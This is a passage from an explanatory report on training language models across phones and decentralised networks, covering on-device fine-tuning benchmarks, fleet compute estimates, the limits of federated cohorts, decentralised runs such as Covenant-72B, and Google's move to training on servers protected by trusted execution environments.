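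The models also did better than models whose adapters were all trained together with no memory limit. With an eight-layer window, the average advantage was 4.5 points for the smaller model and 10.7 for the larger one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training only the layers that matter for the task. Poor settings for ordinary training could also explain such a large gap. The test had just 20 clients, and the paper describes the devices only as heterogeneous hardware.

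Memory limits can also make the shared model worse, because a phone that cannot train the model contributes no data. In a test on Yelp reviews with BERT, a much smaller language model, excluding clients with too little memory lowered accuracy by 8.5% when clients had similar data and by 11.8% when their data differed.

### Why training runs on general processors

A phone's NPU is fast partly because a finished model repeats the same calculations with the same weights, whereas training changes some weights at every step. Li and colleagues note that chips such as Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon also lack good support for backward-pass operations. The NPU system described earlier avoids part of the problem by using the chip only for the frozen matrices.

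The usual training software is another obstacle. Researchers mostly use PyTorch and related Python tools, which Android does not support natively. *MobileFineTuner* lists 13 earlier methods for fine-tuning language models on devices. Seven ran only in simulation, four ran on development boards or PCs, and two ran on phones. One of those two sent the user's data to a server for part of the work, and the other ran PyTorch inside a Linux-like environment on the phone.

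*MobileFineTuner* instead uses its own training software, written in C++, including the code that calculates gradients. On the same type of phone, a step of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B took 107 seconds with this software and 489 seconds with PyTorch. The software runs on the phone's general-purpose processor, and the paper leaves support for accelerators to future work.

### Time, energy and heat

The table shows what it took to fine-tune five models on an iQOO 15 with *MobileFineTuner*. The task was ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and each step used eight sequences of 128 tokens. All the runs finished in fewer than 300 steps.

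| Model | Parameters | Hours | Energy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9.1 | 22 kJ | 1.2 GB |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 24.7 | 58 kJ | 3.9 GB |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24.5 | 62 kJ | 3.3 GB |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 15.6 | 46 kJ | 2.9 GB |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 77.0 | 199 kJ | 9.0 GB |

The finished models were nearly as accurate as models trained with PyTorch on a server. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.1%, compared with 71.4% on the server, and the one-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 75.0%, compared with 77.9%.

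A phone battery of 5,000 milliampere-hours holds about 69 kilojoules. By these figures, training Qwen would use two thirds of a charge and training the larger Gemma model almost three full charges. Actual energy use may be higher, because the Qwen figures imply an average of only 0.8 watts and the software estimates power from a configuration file that lists how much current the phone's components draw.

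In another *MobileFineTuner* test, which offers a rough check, a Huawei nova 9 Pro training the same Qwen model fell below 60% battery after about four hours. If it started fully charged and had a battery of 3,000 to 5,000 milliampere-hours, the whole phone used 1.2 to 1.9 watts. At 60%, the software began pausing between steps to save energy, which increased the time per step from 4.9 to 9.8 minutes.

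Much of the slowness probably comes from the software. At the speed Song and Tang measured on the iPhone, the one-billion-parameter Gemma model would process 1,024 tokens, the size of one *MobileFineTuner* batch, in about 38 seconds. The iQOO, a newer phone, took more than 15 minutes per step. The comparison is inexact because the sequence lengths differ and the iQOO's total may include time spent testing the model.

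Heat is harder to assess. A phone that gets too hot slows its processor, and charging adds to the heat. *MobileFineTuner* logs memory and power but not temperature. Because its runs lasted many hours, its training times should include any slowdown from heat. Song and Tang averaged ten repetitions of a much shorter test, which might not show how fast an iPhone would run after an hour of training.

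### Federated fine-tuning on real devices

In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran federated fine-tuning on real hardware, using *MobileFineTuner* on the phones. They set up 100 clients, 20 for each of five device types: the iQOO 15, three Huawei phones with 6 or 8 gigabytes of memory, and an NVIDIA Jetson development board. Several clients apparently shared each physical device. In each round, ten randomly chosen clients trained and connected to the server by wi-fi.

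The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B on four tasks. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. In SocialIQA, it answers questions about everyday social situations, and in QNLI, it judges whether a passage contains the answer to a question. In local training, each client trained alone on its own data.

| Task | Before training | Local training | FedAvg with LoRA | All data in one place |
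|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 63.2% | 72.0% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| SocialIQA | 56.0% | 59.3% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.1% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| QNLI | 58.2% | 63.9% | 64.8% | 85.8% |

On the first three tasks, federated training achieved 85% to 90% of the improvement from training on all the data in one place. On QNLI it achieved only 24%, and pooling the data was barely better than training alone. Geng and colleagues also divided each dataset into roughly equal parts, whereas real users would have very different amounts of data.

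They then measured the resources needed to reach a target accuracy. The table shows the results for 78% on BoolQ, including a version in which less capable devices trained lower-rank adapters. In split training, each client held only the first layer and the server handled the remaining layers.

| Method | Hours | Data transferred by all clients | Energy | Average peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
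| FedAvg with LoRA | 32.5 | 32.3 GB | 1,467 kJ | 3.5 GB |
| LoRA with mixed ranks | 13.3 | 40.4 GB | 602 kJ | 2.5 GB |
| Split training | 1.0 | 27.2 GB | 45 kJ | 1.2 GB |

These figures may be unreliable because the paper's results conflict. The best reported accuracy was 77.7% for FedAvg and 76.8% for split training, so neither should have reached 78%. The cost tables also conflict. For what appears to be the same test, on another task with fluctuating wi-fi, one table gives 1.1 hours for FedAvg and 12.1 for split training, while an appendix table gives 271 and 8 hours. The figures above come from the main table of costs for reaching a target, which does match its counterpart in the appendix. The large advantage of split training is plausible, since a server with two data-center graphics cards did most of the computation.

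Geng and colleagues do not state whether the energy figures cover one client or all of them, but the figures are probably sums over the ten clients in each round. Dividing energy by time gives about 12.5 watts for every method in the table, which a phone could not sustain for 32 hours. Split across ten clients, that is 1.25 watts each, close to the estimate for the Huawei phone above. The figures cannot include the server, which would use far more.

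On that reading, FedAvg used an average of about 15 kilojoules per client across 100 clients over the whole run, or between a fifth and a third of a battery charge. If the 1,467 kilojoules were for a single phone, that phone would need 21 full charges of a 5,000-milliampere-hour battery. The ratio of energy to time is nearly identical for all three methods, which suggests that the researchers calculated energy from time and an assumed power level. If so, the energy figures add little to the comparison of hours.

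For the one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary LoRA training needed about 10 gigabytes of memory. Only the iQOO had that much, so the other phones could fit only split training, which needed about 1.3 gigabytes. Split training raised accuracy on BoolQ from 59.5% to 64.3%, compared with 70.0% for training on all the data in one place. But Song and Tang trained an adapter for the same model on an iPhone using 0.57 gigabytes of memory, so the failures on the other phones reflect the software and batch size more than a fixed hardware limit.

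### What the operating system allows

Geng and colleagues excluded iPhones because iOS aggressively stops background processes that use a lot of memory, which made long training runs unstable. Partly for this reason, Song and Tang aimed to use less than one gigabyte of memory, and they warn that iOS may also interrupt or reschedule work that takes too long. They measured speed and memory on the phone but used a server to test how well the models learned, so their results do not show that iOS would let a whole training run finish in the background.

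*MobileFineTuner* reports a three-month trial with 28 students who used Android phones. An app on each student's phone fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B at night, using questions and answers it had generated from the student's smartwatch records. GPT-5.5 rated the personalised models' health advice above the original model's in all five categories tested. The app did not combine data or model updates across phones, but the trial shows that people's own phones can fine-tune a model repeatedly.

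Each phone does much less work in federated learning than it would if it trained a model alone, because thousands of phones share the work. Google's 2018 keyboard trial used about 400 sentences per phone, or about 16 sequences of 256 tokens if each sentence has ten tokens. At the iPhone speeds above, one pass over that text would take about two and a half minutes for a one-billion-parameter model and nearly five minutes for a three-billion-parameter one. Meta's Papaya system gave each phone at most four minutes.

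## How much training could a fleet of millions of devices supply?

One phone contributes very little in a few minutes of training, but a company with enough users can combine millions of such contributions. The standard unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rough estimate of what a fleet can supply in one night is:

FLOP per night = devices × share taking part × FLOP per second × seconds of training

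Suppose that 100 million people own a suitable phone and that 1% of the phones take part on a given night. If each of these one million phones sustains 10¹¹ FLOP per second for four hours (14,400 seconds), the fleet performs:

10⁸ × 0.01 × 10¹¹ × 14,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A 1% share roughly fits Google's figures of about 10 million available phones a day and more than a billion Gboard installs. The rate of 10¹¹ is an assumption that measurements on real phones can replace.

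### How fast phones train

For each token, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Full training takes about 6, because the backward pass adds 2 to carry the gradient back through the layers and 2 to calculate the gradients for the weights. Adapter training skips nearly all of the weight-gradient calculation, so it takes about 4.

This lets us convert tokens per second into FLOP per second. The table gives the results for four phones, excluding any work that a phone repeats to save memory. The two Android results come from *MobileFineTuner*, the iPhone 15 result from Song and Tang, and the iPhone 17 result from *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*.

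| Phone | Model size | Tokens per second | FLOP per second | One million such phones for four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei nova 9 Pro | 0.5 billion | 3.5 | 7 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| iQOO 15 | 0.5 billion | 9.5 | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max | 3 billion | 14 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 3 billion | 83 to 89 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP |

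The fastest phone is about 150 times as fast as the slowest, and software accounts for much of the difference. *MobileFineTuner* uses only the phone's general-purpose processor, while the iPhone 17 Pro trained on its graphics processor, which has special units for multiplying matrices. Even on the iPhone, the training software needed repair. MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, contained a fast routine for the backward pass through compressed weights, but the routine had errors and MLX never used it. After the researchers fixed it, a complete run took 1.74 hours instead of 2.55 and used a third less energy. Nine of the ten other software packages they checked had no such routine.

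A company that invested in its software could therefore expect newer phones to train at rates near the top of the range. But a real fleet would also contain many older phones, so 10¹¹ is a reasonable middle value.

Heat lowers the rate during long sessions. The iPhone 17 Pro started at 166 tokens per second and settled at about half that speed. Half of the slowdown came within six minutes, and the speed was close to its final level after 32 to 38 minutes. Pausing after every step completed less work per hour than training continuously, and so did resting for two minutes out of every twelve. The iPhone 15 Pro Max would probably also slow below its rate in the table over four hours.

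Federated learning could avoid much of this slowdown, because each phone needs to train for only a few minutes at a time. An iPhone 17 Pro left idle after an hour of continuous training regained 95% of its lost speed within six minutes. A company could get nearly twice as much work from each minute a phone spends training by having phones take turns, though each phone would train for less of the night.

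The number of usable hours depends partly on the operating system. On the iPhone 17 Pro, an app lost access to the graphics processor within seconds of leaving the foreground, so training required keeping the app open and the screen on. An outside developer could hardly expect a million people to leave an app open all night. Apple could change this rule, and Android already lets some apps keep working in the background.

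The phones would also need to be plugged in. The iPhone 17 Pro drew about 4 watts for training, so four hours would use about 59 kilojoules, slightly more than its battery holds. A million phones would use about 16 megawatt-hours a night.

### What that much arithmetic can train

Training an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes:

4 × 3 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

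At the assumed rate, a million phones could do this much arithmetic in two minutes. They would take about half an hour at the slowest measured rate and about 12 seconds at the fastest. Even 10,000 phones, the most that took part in Google's system at any one time in 2019, could finish in under four hours at 10¹¹ FLOP per second each.

Training a large model from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same million phones about 19 years of nights. That is the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The training would take almost two years if every phone were as fast as the iPhone 17 Pro, and about 270 years if every phone were as slow as the Huawei.

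In theory, a larger fleet would reduce these times. About 70 million phones at the assumed rate could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 nights, and some companies have far more users than that. But much of this computing power would be useless for training one model.

### Why one model cannot use the whole fleet

The first obstacle is memory. Every phone has to hold the whole model, so adding phones does not make room for a larger one. On the iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 gigabytes of memory, iOS let the training app use about 6. The three-billion-parameter model could train on texts of 1,024 tokens within that limit. An eight-billion-parameter model could train on texts of 256 tokens, but iOS stopped the app at 512.

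A model small enough for a phone could not make good use of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a three-billion-parameter model with that much compute would require about 560 trillion tokens, or 560 million from each of a million phones. The average phone in Google's 2018 keyboard trial trained on about 4,000 tokens. One pass over 4,000 tokens on every phone would use about 3% of the fleet's nightly compute for adapter training, so the fleet would run out of fresh text long before it ran out of compute.

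Network traffic is easier to manage. An adapter with 10 million parameters is 20 megabytes at two bytes each, so 10,000 phones would upload 200 gigabytes per round. Over 500 rounds they would upload 100 terabytes, and sending the adapter to them would take about as much again. This is a real expense, but a large technology company could afford it. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, a phone could upload the adapter in under three seconds. A full update to a three-billion-parameter model would take 13 minutes, and 10,000 of them would total 60 terabytes per round.

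Time is a more serious constraint, because each round starts from the model that the previous one produces. At the assumed rate, a phone takes eight minutes to train a three-billion-parameter model's adapter on 4,000 tokens. Even if nothing else took any time, only 30 rounds would fit into a four-hour night, and 500 rounds would take 17 nights. With 10,000 phones in each round, 99% of the million phones would be idle at any moment.

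Slow phones lengthen the rounds further. Geng and colleagues measured this by changing the mix of devices among their 100 clients. All the runs below used ordinary LoRA with federated averaging and reached the same accuracy.

| Clients | Hours |
|---|---|
| All on the fastest device, a development board | 20 |
| 20% on each of five device types | 156 |
| No boards, and half on the slowest phone | 169 |

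If the slowest type of phone makes up 20% of the clients and each round selects ten clients at random, about 89% of rounds include at least one of these phones and have to wait for it. The faster devices therefore do little to shorten the run. This benchmark's timings conflict in places, but the pattern is what one would expect when rounds wait for every selected client.

Phones that drop out have a similar effect. In another of the benchmark's tests, a 10% dropout rate lengthened ordinary LoRA training by 17% and a 50% rate by 83%, with little change in accuracy. Google's practice of inviting extra phones and Meta's asynchronous training reduce these delays, but updates still have to build on earlier ones.

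### Why larger cohorts bring diminishing returns

A company could use more of the fleet by making each cohort larger. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, tested how much this helps by simulating training on images, handwritten characters, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow posts, with cohorts of up to 800 clients.

Raising the number of clients per round from one to ten often sped up training a great deal, but the benefit usually levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50 clients. This happened even with the Stack Overflow dataset, where 50 clients were only about 0.015% of the more than 340,000 available. Larger cohorts still reached some accuracy levels in fewer rounds, and they reached some that small cohorts did not reach within the test's 1,500 rounds. But they processed many more examples for the same gain in accuracy.

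The reason lies in how little the clients' updates have in common. Charles and colleagues found that, after several local steps, the updates from different clients pointed in almost unrelated directions. When such updates are averaged, they largely cancel. For example, the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1 and are at right angles, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. With M updates all at right angles to one another, the average has length:

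1 / √M

Going from 50 clients to 5,000 would therefore shrink the average update tenfold. On Stack Overflow, the measured sizes followed this rule closely after the first few rounds. Only the part of the update that clients share keeps its size, and once the cohort is large enough to make that part clear, adding more clients helps very little.

The coordinator could compensate by taking a larger step in the direction of the average. Charles and colleagues tried increasing the step in proportion to the cohort size, but this made training collapse with cohorts of more than 100. Scaling it with the square root of the cohort size was safer but did not help on every task. Rescaling the average to a fixed length improved how well the models fitted their training data on most tasks.

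Large cohorts also made training more prone to sudden failures. In the test on handwritten characters, training accuracy fell by at least half in a single round at least once in 80% of runs with 800 clients per round, but never in runs with 10. A large cohort is more likely to include a client whose data the current model fits very badly, and that client's update can be very large. Clipping the updates, which differential privacy also requires, prevented all of these failures.

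A compromise is to start with a small cohort and enlarge it during training. In one test, the cohort began at 50 clients and doubled every 300 rounds, up to 800. This used examples nearly as efficiently as a fixed cohort of 50 and ended with an accuracy closer to that of a large cohort.

These were small models trained from scratch, so returns may diminish at a different point for language-model adapters. But Google also saw diminishing returns in production, and its later, much larger cohorts mainly strengthened privacy. A company with a million available phones would probably do better to train many models at once, such as one per language, than to put every phone into a single cohort.

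### Training over the internet with fewer exchanges

Decentralised training on graphics cards faces a similar communication problem. In ordinary data-centre training, the machines combine their gradients after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, this way over 60-megabit-per-second connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of the roughly 235,000 exchanges would take eight days.

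The main way to reduce communication is DiLoCo, a 2023 method much like federated averaging. With up to 500 training steps between exchanges, it needed 500 times less communication and performed only slightly worse.

Other methods make each exchange smaller or overlap it with training. Quantization sends each number with fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, so the machines can keep training during the transfer.

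SparseLoCo combines infrequent exchanges with very heavy compression. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a language model with 72 billion parameters. The method divides most of each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. Compared with sending every number at 32 bits, the saving is:

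(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The machine stores the changes it leaves out of an update and adds most of their value to the next one, so it eventually sends even a small change if that change persists. This works well for a machine that stays in the training run for days, but a phone that takes part only once never sends the changes it stored.

DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as more machines join. According to Epoch AI, training on eight machines takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on one to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by another 1.5, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much as one machine, and a million would need about 15 times as much. Nobody has tested the method at that scale, so these figures are only a rough indication.

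Splitting the model itself between machines, called model parallelism, would address the memory limit. Each machine holds only some of the layers and passes its results to the next. This suits wider models better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic. The company Pluralis Research used a compressed version of this method to train a model with eight billion parameters. With phones, as in split training, a lost connection can hold up the other machines, and the intermediate results could reveal the owner's data.

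Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines. A model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the model learns to produce more attempts like the best ones. Generating attempts is inference, so most machines never need to run a backward pass, and they can work with a model that is a few updates old. To make INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though decentralised training may not have been the cause.

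### How far decentralised runs are from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That was about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models, so the gap had been closing. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

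Epoch AI doubted that decentralised projects could find enough hardware to keep growing so quickly. One of its comparisons was with Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. The network peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation.

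Folding@home is an imperfect guide because training an AI model involves very different computation from simulating proteins. Computing power is also spread unevenly across consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 graphics cards supplied 94% of Folding@home's total, while 4.8 million ordinary processors supplied the rest. At the peak rate, each graphics card averaged about 8 × 10¹² FLOP per second and each processor about 3 × 10¹⁰. The processor figure is within the range measured for phones.

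Epoch AI's more generous comparison was with Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This shows how much money a decentralised network can attract, but the Bitcoin machines could not do the training. From the two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough to keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. It did not expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

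Covenant-72B, completed in 2026, was the largest run of its kind at its release. The table compares it with INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, and counts each participating group of graphics cards as one contributor.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
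| Contributors at one time | Up to 14 | Up to 20, with an average of 16.9 |
| Graphics cards per contributor | Eight H100s | At least eight B200s |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Training time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came roughly 16 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold per year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the frontier and well below 20-fold. Two runs are not enough to establish a new trend, but Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap with the frontier much.

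The resulting model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, an older model trained in a data center, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Llama 2 had trained on almost twice as many tokens.

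Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, and at least 70 contributors did. But few people have even one B200, a data-center chip, at home, let alone eight. The contributors' connections were probably also faster than home broadband. Each update was about 2 gigabytes after compression, and a contributor had to download up to 19 of them per round. Downloading 19 in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues give a limit of 500 megabits per second per node, which is consistent with that speed only if the limit applied to each graphics card separately.

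Under the run's settings, each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute training period, which works out to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A million phones at the assumed rate, training four hours a night, would do about as much arithmetic as four contributors, or about 32 graphics cards, running all day. If every phone were as fast as an iPhone 17 Pro, the fleet would match just over 40 contributors.

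## Why are phone makers training larger models on servers instead?

Google and Apple train the language models they put on phones centrally, then send out the finished weights. They have little need for the phones' computing power, since a million phones training at night match only a few dozen data-center graphics cards. But phones hold messages, recordings and corrections that never appear on the public web. Google has developed two ways to use this data without training large models on phones. It can train on artificial text that imitates what users write, or on the users' data itself, on servers designed so that Google cannot read it.

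### How phones get new versions of a language model

Gemini Nano, Google's language model for Android phones, runs inside a system service called AICore. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* guide for developers, AICore keeps the model up to date and manages its adapters. Apps use AICore for tasks such as summarizing and proofreading, so they don't each need their own copy of the model.

Chang, Huang and Yan (2025), in *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*, explain how Google decides which features need an adapter. Google tests the model in each supported language, using human raters, other language models and statistical measures. If a feature falls short, Google trains a LoRA adapter and ships it with the feature. Users' phones play no part in the process they describe. AICore also keeps no record of users' inputs or the model's outputs, so unlike Gboard, it does not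 store training examples.

Apple's on-device model had about three billion parameters in 2025. Apple (2025) describes compressing it to 2 bits per weight, which would reduce the weights from about 6 gigabytes to 0.75, and then training adapters to recover the lost quality. With these adapters, the compressed model did about 4.6% worse on a mathematics test in several languages and 1.5% better on MMLU. Other adapters support particular features, such as creating a calendar event from a photo of a flyer.

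The training data came from licensed material, public datasets, Apple's web crawler and synthetic sources. Apple says that it does not train its foundation models on users' private personal data or their interactions. It does not list the adapters' data separately.

Apple repeated that statement in June 2026, when it announced a new generation of models built with Google and pre-trained on cloud TPUs, Google's AI chips. The announcement mentions adapters only for an image model that runs on servers, so it is unclear whether the new phone models use them. One of the phone models has 20 billion parameters, most of which stay in the phone's storage. For each request, the phone loads a selection of 1 to 4 billion into memory. This works well for answering one person's question, but a training batch contains many texts, which could each need a different selection.

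Apple also let outside developers train adapters for its 2025 model. According to its *Foundation Models adapter training* guide, developers need a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with graphics cards. The guide suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. A company that can collect a few thousand good examples therefore has little need to train across a fleet of devices.

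Each of these adapters takes up about 160 megabytes. If 6,500 phones, as many as in Google's keyboard training, each uploaded one, they would send about a terabyte per round. Each adapter also works with only one version of the base model, so phones running different versions could not train the same adapter together. Apple has since dropped support for developers' adapters, starting with version 27 of its operating systems, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

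### Artificial text guided by real phones

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google uses large language models to write training data for its keyboard. Google has a model pick out public text on topics people might discuss on their phones and rewrite it as a conversation. The model also writes chats from scratch, such as a user's messages to their family. None of this requires access to users' messages, and engineers can read the generated text before training on it.

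Google tested the artificial text as pre-training data for Gboard's small models. Models pre-trained on it were 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, at predicting the next word than models pre-trained on ordinary web text. But after both kinds of model had also trained on users' phones, those that started with artificial text were only slightly more accurate. Xu and Zhang still consider training on real data critical before launching these models. They report that adapting small models to users' typing has improved important measures of keyboard performance by 3% to 13%.

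For proofreading, Google uses its Gemini model to insert common typing and grammar mistakes into artificial sentences. A smaller model can then learn to fix errors from the pairs of damaged and correct sentences. This work contributed to the Gemini Nano proofreading feature that Google offers to Android apps.

Phones can still influence the larger models indirectly. Google first trains a small model on users' phones, with federated learning and differential privacy. This model learns what real typing looks like, so its scores help show how typical an artificial sentence is. A second model uses the scores to predict which examples will help a large model perform well in the real keyboard, and Google gives those examples more weight in training. Xu and Zhang report that this improved the fine-tuning of Gboard's proofreading model, but they give no figure for the gain.

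The large model thus learns something about users without running on their phones during training. However, reweighting can only emphasise sentences already in the artificial text. If users adopt a new slang word that never appears there, the large model will not learn it this way.

### Google's case for moving the training

In October 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed using trusted execution environments on servers because they considered models with billions of parameters infeasible to train on a fleet of phones, even with adapters. In one version, phones would still compute the updates and the protected server would pool them. This would remove much of the coordination between phones, but models would still be limited to 10 to 20 million parameters. Training much larger models would require a second version, in which the server would also compute the updates and would therefore need the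 users' examples.

This conflicts with the usual definition of federated learning, so Daly and colleagues based their new one on users' control over their data. Under it, clients decide which programs may use their data and how those programs must anonymize the results.

There is a reasonable argument for this change, since model updates can reveal the text they were computed from even when that text stays on the phone. But the term "federated" no longer indicates where training takes place, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that it has never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

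### How a server can train on data its owner cannot read

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A trusted execution environment is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what a program is doing. The processor also takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint, so a phone can check whether a distant server is running the code that Google has published, a process called remote attestation.

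Google writes the training program and includes it in an access policy, which lists every program that may process the data. It then signs the policy and publishes it in a public log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone can detect later changes to the log. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. A phone selects the data for the task and fetches the policy, along with a public encryption key. The key comes from a key service that itself runs in trusted execution environments.
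2. The phone checks that the key service is running the published software and that the policy is in the log. If either check fails, it uploads nothing.
3. The phone encrypts its data, binds the policy to it cryptographically and uploads both. Its part is then finished.
4. When Google starts the training, a protected server asks the key service for the decryption keys. The service releases them only if the server's software and training program match the policy.
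5. That server checks other protected servers in the same way and divides the work among them. They train the model over many rounds, limiting each phone's influence and adding noise for differential privacy.
6. Google receives only the noisy versions of the model that the program releases. After a set period, the key service deletes the keys, which makes the uploads unreadable.

The key service must also stop Google from repeating a round. If Google could run the same round 100 times with fresh noise, it could average the results and reduce the noise tenfold. The service therefore records what each program has released. In an example from September 2026, Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release the model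 from round 200 again with different noise.

The design also protects against the fake clients that a dishonest company could use to defeat secure aggregation. The policy guarantees that the program will add enough noise to protect each phone's owner, even if every other client is fake.

### What Google has trained this way

Google first used the system for analytics, including finding words missing from Gboard's dictionary. In October 2025, Lagzdin and Ramage announced its use in Recorder, a transcription app for Pixel phones, in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Users who have agreed to help improve the app upload some of their encrypted transcripts. A language model with four billion parameters sorts these by topic inside a trusted execution environment, and Google sees only noisy totals. In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still described analytics as the system's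 main use in production and training as a promising next step.

By September 2026, Google was using the new system to train Gboard models. Daly and colleagues compared it with the old system on a Japanese model. Each ran for 3,000 rounds, using data from 6,500 phones per round. The old system took 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point in that time, it used data from 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million were never given any work, and 6.5 million were given some but never finished it. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it in the training that followed.

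Collecting the data first also reduces the noise needed for privacy, because the server can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In the old system, the spacing depended on when people charged their phones. The table shows the difference for an English model after 5,000 rounds. The last row gives the noise multiplier each system would need for the same privacy guarantee.

| | Training on phones | Training on servers |
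|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of one phone's data | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then tested English models from the new system with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best one used about a third of the current model's privacy budget, measured in zCDP, with no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions. With Google's usual δ, the standard conversion gives an ε of at most about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the current one, a smaller improvement than the threefold difference in zCDP. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

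The new system improves privacy and speed, but it has not yet produced the larger models that Google wanted it for. By September 2026, it had trained models with up to 10 million parameters, a size the old system could also handle. Daly and colleagues write that much larger models may need graphics cards inside the trusted execution environments and faster communication between the servers. In June 2026, Apple announced that it had worked with Google and NVIDIA to run its largest model on protected graphics cards in Google's cloud, which suggests that suitable hardware is available. But Apple uses the model there only to answer requests, and training would need more memory and communication.

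### What users still have to trust

The main objection to this approach is that users' text leaves their phones, and its protection then depends on hardware in a data center run by someone else. Eichner and colleagues exclude several attacks from their guarantees. Someone with physical access to a server might tap the connections between its chips, and the researchers know of no defence against this. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from patterns such as the timing of operations or the size of messages. The processor itself may also have flaws. Eichner and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the first version of the system would not fully withstand a malicious data center operator who could exploit such flaws. In 2025, Lagzdin and Ramage likewise qualified their privacy claims, citing known weaknesses in current hardware.

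The new system protects users better as long as the hardware works, but they could lose more if it fails, because an attacker could then read the training examples directly. Under the old system, an attacker who obtained a phone's update would still have had to reconstruct the text. But when Google did not use secure aggregation, its server received those updates without anyone having to break any hardware.

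Cryptography could provide a second layer of protection, as it does in the aggregation protocol that Gascón and Raykova announced. But that protocol only adds up numbers, while the new training system has to decrypt users' examples to learn from them.

Public inspection has limits too. Phones accept policies that Google has signed and published. The design lets phones require a second signature from an independent auditor, but in March 2025 Eichner and colleagues wrote that the production system did not use this option. Outsiders can find a bad policy only if they check the log. Google can also keep some of its code private if that code handles one user's data at a time and the public program adds the privacy protections afterwards.

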